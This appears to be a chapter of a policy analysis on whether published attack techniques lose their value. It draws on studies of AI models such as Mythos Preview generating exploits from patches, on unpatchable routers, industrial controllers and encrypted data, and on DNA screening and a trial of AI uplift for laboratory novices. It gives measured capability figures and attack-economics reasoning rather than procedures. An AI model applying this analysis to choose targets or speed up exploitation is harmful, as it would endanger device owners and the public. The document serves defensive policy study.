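Mosk checked whether finding more flaws had overwhelmed the people who fix them, using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers and publishes an advisory once a fix is out. The Glasswing firms took no longer to fix flaws than before the launch, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Even before the launch, though, they had fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days of the report. The groups that package Linux for users passed on fixes for flaws in the Glasswing firms' software as quickly as before, typically within a day.

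These records include only flaws that somebody has fixed and published. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across all thirteen firms, and at that rate publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough, because the 470 include minor flaws and the partners also searched software that belongs to others. Still, Mosk thinks fixing flaws may become the next constraint.

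He also can see when a maker releases a fix, but not when users install it. The survival curves for known exploited flaws suggest that installation accounts for much of the time.

### Fewer attacks, or just more flaws?

Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. This drop does not by itself show that the model prevented attacks, because the share can fall even if no attacks are prevented.

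Suppose a group of firms publishes 400 flaws a month and attackers use 6 of them, or 1.5%. The firms then find and publish another 800 flaws that no attacker was using. Attackers still use 6, and the share falls to 0.5% only because more flaws were published.

The data fit this explanation. Of the flaws that the Glasswing firms published each month, attackers used about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch, and Mosk finds no significant change relative to the 26 other large firms. Dilution is likely because a flaw that a company finds by searching its code is usually one nobody was attacking, whereas many zero-days become public because someone noticed an attack. If the programme were preventing zero-day attacks, their number should fall as well as their share. The number may still fall, since attackers had probably prepared most of their 2026 zero-days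 before the launch.

The finding of "no significant change" is also weak, because attacks on newly published flaws are rare. For all flaws exploited within three months, the 95% interval runs from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. For attacks that began only after publication, which matter most to the argument from publicity, it runs from a 78% fall to almost a tripling. The decline in the share is also uncertain. It is statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with the Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with the others. Because only thirteen firms received access, Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

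Unlike attacks, public exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures. The number of Glasswing firms' flaws with such code grew by about two thirds relative to the 26 other firms. The later flaws also scored no lower than earlier ones on a public system that predicts which flaws attackers will use. Attackers thus had a larger number of promising flaws and more free code, but they do not seem to have used more flaws. This fits the work-averse model, in which attackers can handle only a limited number of attacks and choose the most profitable. They may also just need more time, since attackers often start using a flaw long after its publication and the study follows each one for at most three months.

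AI could remove that limit on capacity. During the study, attackers had no access to Mythos Preview, and the public versions of competing models restricted dangerous uses. But the gap between Mythos Preview and public models was not enormous. Mosk cites a test on 898 real flaws in which Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and OpenAI's public model GPT-5.5 built them for 120. The study's results may therefore describe a short period in which defenders had better tools.

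### From patch to exploit

Many fixes reach users as compiled programs, which people find hard to read. Working out the flaw behind such a fix used to take considerable expertise and often days or weeks, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026). The paper introduces a test of whether AI agents can do it.

In the Windows test by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview worked without source code. It first demonstrated a flaw after 31 minutes, and the slowest of its eight full exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). It could crash the machine with 18 of the 21 flaws, and some coverage wrongly reported these crashes as exploits. Microsoft had rated attacks on 14 of the flaws "less likely" or "unlikely", according to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*. Owners who use such ratings to decide what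 to patch first may be relying on a judgement about human attackers.

A parallel test used 18 Firefox patches. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview built eight exploits in about twelve hours, while Opus 4.8 built two and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. The first exploit was ready within an hour of the patch being published, 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired browser. Firefox is open source, so a fix can be visible in its code before users can install it.

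*PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 97.1% of the fixes were public before the flaw's official entry, by a median of 18 days. An attacker who uses a capable model to watch code changes could start work on an attack before most owners have heard of the flaw.

Other systems aim for volume. In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, valmarelox describes one that turns public advisories and patches into exploits in 10 to 15 minutes for about $1 each. It tests them on a vulnerable application that it also builds, so a success does not prove that the exploit works on a real product. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system that uses the original software, and *FORGE* (2026) reports its results. Forkast reports that Quantro ran a larger test.

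| Test | Flaws tried | Share exploited | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | 21 | 38% | Up to 5.7 hours each | About $2,000 per exploit |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | 18 | 44% | About 12 hours for all eight | – |
| *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* | 841 | 51% | – | $2.77 per flaw |
| Quantro | 3,029 | 72% | Median 11 minutes | $2.83 per exploit |

The costs differ by a factor of about 700 because the Windows exploits had to do more. The cheaper exploits show that a flaw is real in a prepared copy of the software. For the Windows exploits, the model had to defeat a machine's protections and give an ordinary user full control of it. Both figures cover only the exploit, not the rest of an attack.

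Many failures in the 841-flaw test had little to do with the flaws themselves. The system could not set up the software in 110 cases and ran out of time or money in 198, so a larger budget might have raised its success rate. Complicated software was a more serious obstacle in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), where the best three of twenty agents did well on simple code libraries but consistently failed on services with several connected parts and a login. Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and the WordPress attack of July 2026 suggests that this obstacle has shrunk.

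It is harder to show that attackers have become faster in practice. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) presents a public dataset in which the median time from disclosure to the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025–26. It cautions that the zero is partly due to rounding to whole days and that the data do not prove AI caused the fall. If the years are those of disclosure, the recent figures are also biased toward short delays, because a flaw published in 2026 cannot yet have an exploit that took two years to appear. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports a median delay of 610 days among flaws whose exploit code became public after disclosure. Because the figures differ so much, the direction of the trend is more believable than its size.

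### Who loses when exploits appear sooner?

A faster exploit does not harm all owners equally. Take a flaw that nobody attacks before its patch comes out. If attackers need E days to build an exploit and an owner needs I days to install the patch, the owner is exposed for

max(0, I − E) days

Here is what happens when E falls from 14 days to 6 hours:

| Owner installs the patch after | Exposure when an exploit takes 14 days | Exposure when it takes 6 hours |
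|---|---|---|
| 10 days | None | 9.75 days |
| 30 days | 16 days | 29.75 days |
| 300 days | 286 days | 299.75 days |

Faster exploits mainly take protection away from organisations that were following the usual advice. The owner who patches within ten days used to be safe from this flaw and no longer is. The slowest owner is hardly worse off, because attackers already had most of a year to exploit it.

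Writing patches faster helps mainly against zero-days, because for other vulnerabilities an earlier patch also gives attackers an earlier start. Installing patches sooner matters more than writing them faster, as it does in Lohn and Jackson's model.

This creates a risk for programmes like Glasswing. The benefit of fixing a hidden flaw outweighs the risk if users install the fix quickly. If they do not, and attackers have a model like Mythos Preview, doubling the number of fixes could give attackers many more usable exploits against users who are slow to update.

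### Three views of the race

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then asked how AI would change each. He concluded that AI will strengthen some and weaken others, and he does not say which side will benefit more overall. Two of the attackers' advantages on his list directly affect patching. Defenders need their systems to stay reliable and have more bureaucracy than attackers, and a model that writes a patch in minutes removes neither constraint.

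In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues expected attackers to gain more from AI than defenders in the short term. They found that defenders were using AI to detect threats but were not widely using it to sort flaws by urgency or repair them. They recommended giving defenders early access to new models, as Anthropic did a year later. The Glasswing results suggest that early access helps defenders find flaws, but not that it outweighs the attackers' gains.

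Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, deliberately takes an optimistic view. A defender who finds and patches a flaw denies it to attackers for good, and defenders can share the cost of searching. He imagines networks in which AI agents constantly find and repair flaws without waiting for the software's maker, though licences would have to change. But he is less confident that AI can patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patches need broader testing. Large organisations delay updates for fear of breaking something. He thinks defenders would gain the advantage if AI could test updates on realistic copies of these organisations' systems, but that otherwise attackers would still have time to exploit flaws before updates were installed.

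All three views therefore leave room for the position that repair is the bottleneck, and records of real attacks support it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* could determine whether the first evidence of a patch or of exploitation came earlier for 366 flaws. The patch came first for 307 of them (84%), typically by about six months. The true share is probably lower, because the exploitation dates come mostly from catalogue listings, which can lag behind the attacks. Even so, attackers were often recorded using flaws long after a patch was available.

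Fixes sometimes stall before they reach device owners. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked 17 flaws in the core of Linux that its AI system could exploit on Android, which uses the same core. Makers maintain many branches, or versions, of that core, and each needs its own copy of a fix. The fix was missing in 915 combinations of flaw and branch. The study could establish a minimum exposure time for 196 of these cases, and in 82 of them the branch was still receiving support.

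Software makers can shorten the part of the process they control. For packages written for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript outside the browser, *X.js* (2026) found that the share of security advisories without a recorded patch fell from 70% in the years up to 2018 to 6% in 2026. The typical gap between the repaired version and the advisory shrank from 162 days to between one and five, so owners of this software now usually hear about a flaw within days of being able to fix it. Much of that improvement came before Mythos Preview existed. The remaining delay is mostly on the owners' side, and so far AI has reduced the time they can safely wait before patching more than the time they need to patch. AI defenders in simulated networks acted quickly, but they also cut off services, which owners who test patches before installing them are trying to avoid.

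## Which machines and records cannot be repaired?

Owners who install patches late at least have patches to install. Some devices will never get another one, and no patch can protect data that an attacker has already copied. Such targets are a problem for premise 4, that the attacks that matter are attacks on adaptive targets. A target can adapt to a documented technique only if three conditions hold:

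1. A fix exists.
2. Someone is able and willing to apply it.
3. The fix arrives before the harm.

A target that fails this test may still get some protection from its surroundings. An attacker's chance of success is roughly

r × q

where r is the chance of reaching the target and q is the chance that the technique works once the attacker is there. A repair lowers q. Without one, q stays where it was when the technique became public, and defenders can only lower r, for example by cutting the device off from the internet.

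### Where publication helps defenders less

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. They were writing about AI research, where researchers had borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security.

How much publishing a technique helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. People in a "Goldilocks zone" gain most, because they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to spread. A flawed lock is harder to fix than a flawed website, for example, because a company can change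 its own site at once, while the lock has to be replaced on every door.

Some of their examples show how much fields differ:

| Field | What becomes public | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A flaw in a program | Often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet |
| Master-key locks | A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Little, short of replacing the whole system |
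| Drones | Better flying hardware | Little that was cheap and effective in 2020, since a drone can approach an oil facility from many directions |
| Nuclear weapons | How to enrich uranium | Almost nothing, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker |

This argument relies on examples, not measurements, and it makes software look easier to repair than the survival curves do. It fits a phone that updates itself overnight much better than a router whose maker has stopped updating it. AI may also widen the Goldilocks zone, because less skilled people could use published research if a model can explain it and help them apply it. Where no good fix exists, defenders get no comparable benefit from the same model.

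### Routers and cameras

A router passes traffic between a home or office network and the internet. It becomes unsupported when its manufacturer stops monitoring it for defects and issuing updates, according to CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026). Flaws discovered after that normally go unfixed. According to Schneier, much of the software in connected devices has no security team, and some of it cannot be patched at all.

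People keep these devices for a long time. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Services Target End-of-Life Routers to Launch Attacks* (2025) warned of criminals who take over old routers and sell access to them. SlashGear's *The FBI Says These Wi-Fi Routers Are Unsafe, And Here's Why* lists models from that warning. They date from 2009 to 2011, so some were still worth attacking 14 to 16 years later.

Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* also has figures on how attackers use flaws in Chinese firms' products, though it does not separate supported devices from unsupported ones. Of the 3,906 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, attackers had used 63 by late October 2026, mostly in routers and cameras. The median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 175 days, compared with zero for the thirteen Glasswing firms. Attackers were already using 25% of the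 Chinese firms' exploited flaws when those flaws became public, compared with 57% of the Glasswing firms'.

Mosk concludes that attacks on Chinese products are "observed later, not less often". Either the attacks began late, and the flaws were still worth using half a year after they became public, or they began early and nobody noticed for months. Neither reading supports premise 2, that defenders act on what they know. The true median delay may be even longer, because Mosk could follow the newest flaws for only seven months. Official warnings were also rare. CISA's KEV catalogue listed about 6% of the 63 flaws, or roughly four, compared with 72% of the Glasswing firms' exploited flaws.

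Owners of infected routers often have little reason to act, because they may notice nothing and the harm falls mainly on other people. The FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* estimates that one criminal service had compromised and sold access to about 369,000 routers and other devices since 2020. The buyers send traffic through these devices to hide where they are.

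An unsupported device can also endanger well-maintained systems. CISA warns that state-backed attackers use such devices to enter modern networks that still get updates. The servers behind an unsupported router may pass the three-part test even though the router fails it.

But the lack of patches is only part of the problem. NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), a joint advisory with other countries' agencies, describes a unit of Russia's security service FSB that has used at least two published flaws in Cisco devices. One dates from 2018, and the other, from 2008, affects only devices that no longer get support. The unit's main method, however, is to scan for routers that accept default or common passwords, which owners can often change even on an old device. The FBI detected the unit collecting the settings of thousands of devices linked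 to American organisations within a year.

Owners can lower r without a patch. The FBI recommends replacing end-of-life routers or, if that isn't possible, turning off remote administration and restarting them, according to WaterISAC's *Cyber Criminal Services Target End-of-Life Routers to Launch Attacks*. Turning off remote administration stops attackers from opening the administration page from the internet, so a flaw in that page is of little use to them.

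Replacing an unsupported device removes it as a target. A CISA directive from early 2026 gives US federal civilian agencies three months to list their unsupported network devices, a year to remove those already past their support dates, and 18 months to remove all the unsupported devices they have identified, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Even the one-year deadline is about twice Mosk's 175 days. The directive does not apply to companies or households, many of which probably replace a router only when it breaks.

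### Industrial equipment that obeys anyone

Power grids, waterworks and factories depend on controllers, small computers that open valves and switch motors on and off. Many controllers date from a time when only trusted staff could reach them. Modbus, a common language for sending them commands, was introduced in 1979, and its basic form cannot check who sent a command. An attacker who can reach such a controller may not need an exploit, because the controller carries out any correctly written command. There is no mistake for a patch to correct, since the equipment is working as its designers intended.

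In 2022, the security company Forescout published 56 weaknesses in industrial equipment from ten manufacturers. Many involved missing or weak checks on who sent a command. The count gives a sense of how common the problem is, but it doesn't measure how often attackers exploit it.

In January 2024, attackers cut the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv for nearly two days by sending Modbus commands to the heating controllers, according to the security company Dragos. They probably got in through a router that was not adequately separated from the controllers. In a joint advisory of April 2026, US agencies warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting industrial controllers across American critical infrastructure. That is evidence that attackers can reach this equipment, but they can also take control of it through weak passwords and ordinary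 software flaws.

Newer equipment can check who sends a command, but getting that protection means buying new equipment or putting a protective device in front of the old equipment, often during a planned shutdown. Industrial equipment commonly stays in service for 20 years or more, so the technique may remain fully effective that long for anyone who can reach an old controller.

Isolation can still make that technique hard to use. A controller rarely needs to be reachable from the public internet, and operators can separate it from office computers and watch for commands from unexpected machines. Schneier also imagines AI systems that inspect traffic and block attacks before they reach software that nobody can patch. These measures need upkeep, because one forgotten connection can restore the attacker's access. A model's knowledge of old industrial languages therefore helps an attacker far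 more against a plant like the one in Lviv than against a well-isolated one.

### Flaws in hardware

The master-key weakness that Shevlane and Dafoe describe became public in 2003. Locksmiths called the researcher who published it irresponsible, perhaps because they were used to products that nobody can update remotely.

Some flaws in computer hardware also cannot be repaired. In 2019, a researcher published an exploit for a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones released between 2011 and 2017. Apple had stored this code in read-only memory, so no update could change it. The exploit remained fully effective against those phones, but an attacker had to connect a cable to the phone, and restarting the phone removed the effect. Owners could protect themselves by keeping hold of their phones, and the number of vulnerable phones fell as people bought newer ones.

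Software can partly protect against other hardware flaws. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting work on it early. Spectre, a group of attacks disclosed in January 2018, uses traces of that early work to read information that should be secret. Software makers have blocked particular versions, sometimes making programs slower, but researchers have kept finding new ones. Removing the cause would require giving up most of the guessing, which would make processors much slower.

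Some form of Spectre attack therefore remains possible, but criminals seem to have found little use for it. An attacker usually has to run a program on the victim's machine first, and someone who can do that tends to have easier options. This fits the work-averse model, in which attackers ignore most of the flaws they could use. A flaw that can't be fully repaired may matter less than a repairable one that is easy to exploit.

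### Encrypted data that someone has already copied

An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and keep them until someone finds a way to read them. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor described how a sufficiently large quantum computer could break the kind of encryption that internet connections use to agree on secret keys. Nobody is known to have built one large enough, but defenders have begun to respond, which they rarely do before anyone can carry out a published attack. In 2024, the US standards institute NIST published standards for replacement methods meant to resist such a computer.

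The new methods protect only messages that people send after switching to them. Suppose an organisation switches in year m, the old encryption becomes breakable in year b, and its information has to stay secret for s years. A recorded message causes harm if its sender sent it

after year b − s and before year m

If the switch comes in 2030 and the break in 2040, both invented dates, the exposure depends on how long the secret has to last:

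| Information | Has to stay secret for | Messages at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-card number | 4 years | None |
| Business plan | 12 years | Those sent from 2028 to 2030 |
| Medical history | 40 years | Those sent from 2000 to 2030 |

These messages are at risk only if someone recorded them, and it is not publicly known how much traffic anyone has stored for this purpose.

For a recorded message, r is already 1 because the attacker has the copy, and isolation or monitoring cannot lower it. The value of q is close to zero now but could jump to 1 when a suitable machine exists. The documented technique would then become more valuable with age.

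Owners can sometimes make recorded data worthless, for example by changing a password, but nobody can change their medical history. Deleting old files sooner leaves less to steal later but does nothing about copies already taken. AI models' knowledge of Shor's algorithm also adds little to the danger for now, because breaking the encryption this way still requires a powerful enough quantum computer. That would change if a person or a model found a way to break it with an ordinary computer.

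### A router that nobody remembers

Suppose a contractor installed a router in a company's storeroom years ago and left no record of it. The manufacturer still issues patches, and the company would install them, but nobody there knows the router exists. Nobody can decide to apply a patch, so the router fails the test for now.

A router that is missing from a company's records but still supported by its manufacturer could be repaired as soon as somebody found it. CISA advises organisations to scan their networks for undocumented devices, and its directive gives federal agencies two years to set up a process for doing this continuously. Scans can miss vulnerable systems, as Equifax's did. Attackers can also scan the internet for vulnerable devices, and may find the router before the company does.

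Someone other than the owner can also apply a fix. Many devices install their manufacturers' updates automatically. In an unusual case, iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the FBI obtained court permission to repair thousands of privately owned routers without their owners' prior knowledge. Russian military intelligence had been using the routers to collect passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Thwarts DNS Hijacking Network Controlled by Russian APT28 Hackers* reports that the FBI's commands restored legitimate settings and closed the route the spies had used to get in.

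This repair could prevent further theft, but it came too late to protect the passwords that the spies had already collected. It covered only the American part of a worldwide network, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, and an owner can undo it by resetting the router to its factory settings. Governments are unlikely to repair every neglected device this way, since each operation needs a court's approval and careful testing on the affected models.

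Whether a target can adapt depends on who maintains it as well as on how it was built. Some of the 369,000 devices in the criminal network may have had patches available, according to BGR's *The FBI Just Named 18 Popular Routers*, so some that seem unrepairable may only be unmaintained. An attacker can use the same old exploit on unmaintained and unsupported devices. An inventory or an automatic update can save the unmaintained ones, but the unsupported ones need to be isolated or replaced.

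## Does biological and chemical attack knowledge lose its value?

A company that finds its forgotten router can install the missing patch, but people can't patch their bodies in the same way. Someone who reads a paper on a poison can avoid the substance or wear protection, but their body will still respond to it as bodies did a century ago. The human body therefore usually fails the first condition of the three-part test for an adaptive target, which is that a fix exists.

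Infectious disease is a partial exception because the immune system adapts. But it adapts through infection or vaccination, not through the publication of an attack technique, and a population's immunity can fall again.

### How Nigeria lost its protection against mpox

Health workers ended smallpox through mass vaccination and close tracking of cases. The last natural case came in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980, according to *Enhancing the Immunogenicity of Vaccinia Virus*. Routine vaccination stopped soon afterwards. That was reasonable, since the disease was gone and the vaccine caused severe reactions in a small percentage of people. But the vaccine had also protected people against mpox, a related disease.

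Nguyen and colleagues, in *Reemergence of Human Monkeypox and Declining Population Immunity*, modelled the consequences in Nigeria. In simplified form,

population immunity = share vaccinated × protection per vaccinated person

Researchers assumed that 77.2% of Nigerians had received the smallpox vaccine in 1970 and that it was 85% effective against mpox, so population immunity was about 66%. By the end of the study period, 90.7% of the population was neither vaccinated nor immune, according to *Monkeypox*, a review of disease models. Even if the vaccine's protection had never faded, the remaining 9.3% would have given a population immunity of only about 8%. Most of the fall therefore happened because vaccinated people died and unvaccinated people were born.

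Fading protection lowers population immunity further. If a vaccinated person loses 1.29 percentage points of protection a year, as in the model, about 27% protection is left after 45 years, and population immunity drops to about 2.5%. That rate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval is consistent with anything from 60% protection to none after 45 years. *Serological differentiation between Mpox infection and vaccine-induced immunity* cites a study in which more than 90% of vaccinated people kept stable immune responses for 25 to 75 years. Older people may therefore be safer than the Nigerian model implies, although a measurable response in the blood does not guarantee protection. This does not apply to younger people, who never had the vaccine.

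Other countries differ in how much smallpox immunity they have left. *Serological Immunity to Smallpox in New South Wales, Australia*, a blood survey, found very little there. It suggests that over 20% of people may still have some immunity in countries that once vaccinated everyone, though nobody knows how strong it is.

The documented macro and GPS techniques lost value as defences improved, but the defence against smallpox weakened while scientists kept their knowledge of the virus. Governments can restore that defence by vaccinating again, but only if they have enough vaccine and time to distribute it.

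### What can adapt around the body

Where defenders can't change the target, they can make it harder to reach and limit the harm after an attack. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, describes four layers of defence against a large biological attack: control of dangerous information, control of materials, early detection of misuse, and a fast response that also identifies the attacker. Guerra wants several layers because someone will find a way around any single one.

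The response to Covid-19 gives a realistic idea of how quickly some of these defences arrive. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, weeks after the first known patients fell ill. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine eleven months later, in December. That was exceptionally fast for a new vaccine. Researchers have been trying to develop one for HIV since the 1980s without success. A year after Britain's authorisation, most people in low-income countries still had not received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine.

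Poisons leave much less time to respond. A victim may need treatment within minutes or hours, so a treatment must already exist and hospitals must already have it. Doctors who know about a poison can prepare for it, but preparation costs money every year and may never be needed.

Governments also restrict materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and makes member states declare certain chemicals and accept inspections. It cannot ban every dangerous chemical, because many have industrial uses. Controls on biological material are patchier. American border agents can seize a suspect shipment but have no standard procedure for identifying its contents, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

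### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely buy DNA that companies make to order. Companies that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Of all biological defences, screening gains the most from publicity, because the database consists of documented threats.

Screening also relies on known examples. Jason Gammack, who works at a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that it works when a threat resembles something already known, but becomes less reliable when AI redesigns a sequence and keeps its dangerous function. Premise 3, that defences also stop close variants, is therefore as doubtful here as it was for detection rules in computer security.

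Nucleic acid synthesis screening has developed slowly. In 2002, researchers showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and companies developed software for voluntary screening in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In April 2024, the US government made screening a condition of its research funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A year later, a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace the rules.

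According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement screening policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus work. By comparison, computer owners in the Qualys data took about 16 days to fix half of the known exploited flaws.

The new policy is stricter than the old one. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that a government institute has tested. The machines must not run any job that approved software has not cleared. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

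But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. American rules would still miss many suppliers abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) says foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers, and describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

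Screening therefore meets some of the conditions for fast decay but not others. The method exists, and it takes little effort compared with a vaccination campaign. But companies pay for screening that protects other people, and Gammack notes that companies that skip it may win orders away from competitors that don't.

Screening also doesn't reach every supplier, and even its supporters don't expect it to soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. That could leave a fifth of companies without full screening, so Sentinel Bio also aims to make it hard for outsiders to tell which companies those are.

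### Knowledge that remains true may not be enough

A description of a weapon can stay correct forever without enabling its reader to make one. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" towards an attack. The attacker also has to obtain materials, produce a weapon that works and deliver it. Information from old publications leaves most of this work still to be done.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with ample money and scientifically trained members, attempted both biological and chemical attacks in the 1990s. Its biological attempts caused no known deaths, but its release of nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Published knowledge, money and training were enough for the cult to carry out a deadly chemical attack but not a biological one.

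The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, fit the idea that experience matters. The FBI concluded that the sender was a government scientist who had worked with the bacterium for many years, although an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the material came from.

Two cases are too few to show how often other groups would fail. Groups that gave up early left few records, and nobody in either case could ask an AI model for help.

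### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that kind of help in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus.

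The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants got safety training but no technical guidance. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
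| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not given) |
| Statistical model, three central tasks | – | – | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| Statistical model, a typical similar task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The first row compares four people with five, so it is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

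They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people succeeded. With it, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval ranges from a reduction to an increase of more than two and a half times. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. This suggests some benefit, though the steps are not independent because people had to pass the early ones to reach the later ones.

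A modest benefit per task could grow over a long project. If a novice has a 30% chance of completing each of five independent stages, the chance of completing all of them is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Multiplying the chance at each stage by 1.4 raises the total to about 1.3%, more than five times higher but still small. The trial shows no sign of such growth, since the estimate for the three central tasks together (1.32) is no higher than the estimate for a single typical task. The stages are probably not independent, because the same capable people tend to succeed at several. The intervals are too wide to exclude a larger combined effect.

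The trial also left out two hard parts of any real project, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never joined the tasks into one continuous process. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a manual skill that text describes poorly.

### Would newer models help more?

Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and later work supports the warning. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only thing that held the novices back. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same problems, which could remove that obstacle.

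More accurate advice from newer models may not lead to equally large gains in the laboratory. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The AI group could use o3 from the first day, yet slightly fewer of its members completed the central tasks than in the internet-only group.

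Researchers also disagree about how much protection inexperience offers. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience as a barrier, because some kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They draw on roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, their own and their colleagues'. The trial supports part of their case, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which many people had expected to require a teacher. But fewer than 7% completed the central sequence even with a fully equipped laboratory, so inexperience was a much stronger barrier to the whole process than to its easier parts.

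A low success rate hinders biological and chemical attackers more than mass hackers, because months of laboratory work are harder to repeat than an exploit. Repeated attempts also need more materials and give others more chances to notice. But a single success could harm far more people than a typical computer break-in, so even a small increase in its probability may matter.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

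Anthropic assesses its models against two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model reaches CB-1, which concerns known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, according to *CB Threat Models*. The earlier wording of CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, focused on help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic revised that wording in 2026, and a model now reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though the new standard seems more demanding.

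Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to its transparency page, Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same chemical and biological protections. This classification is partly a precaution and does not mean that a novice has made a weapon with a model's help. It is still a more worrying judgement than the 2025 trial alone would suggest, and it covers newer models and a wider range of help.

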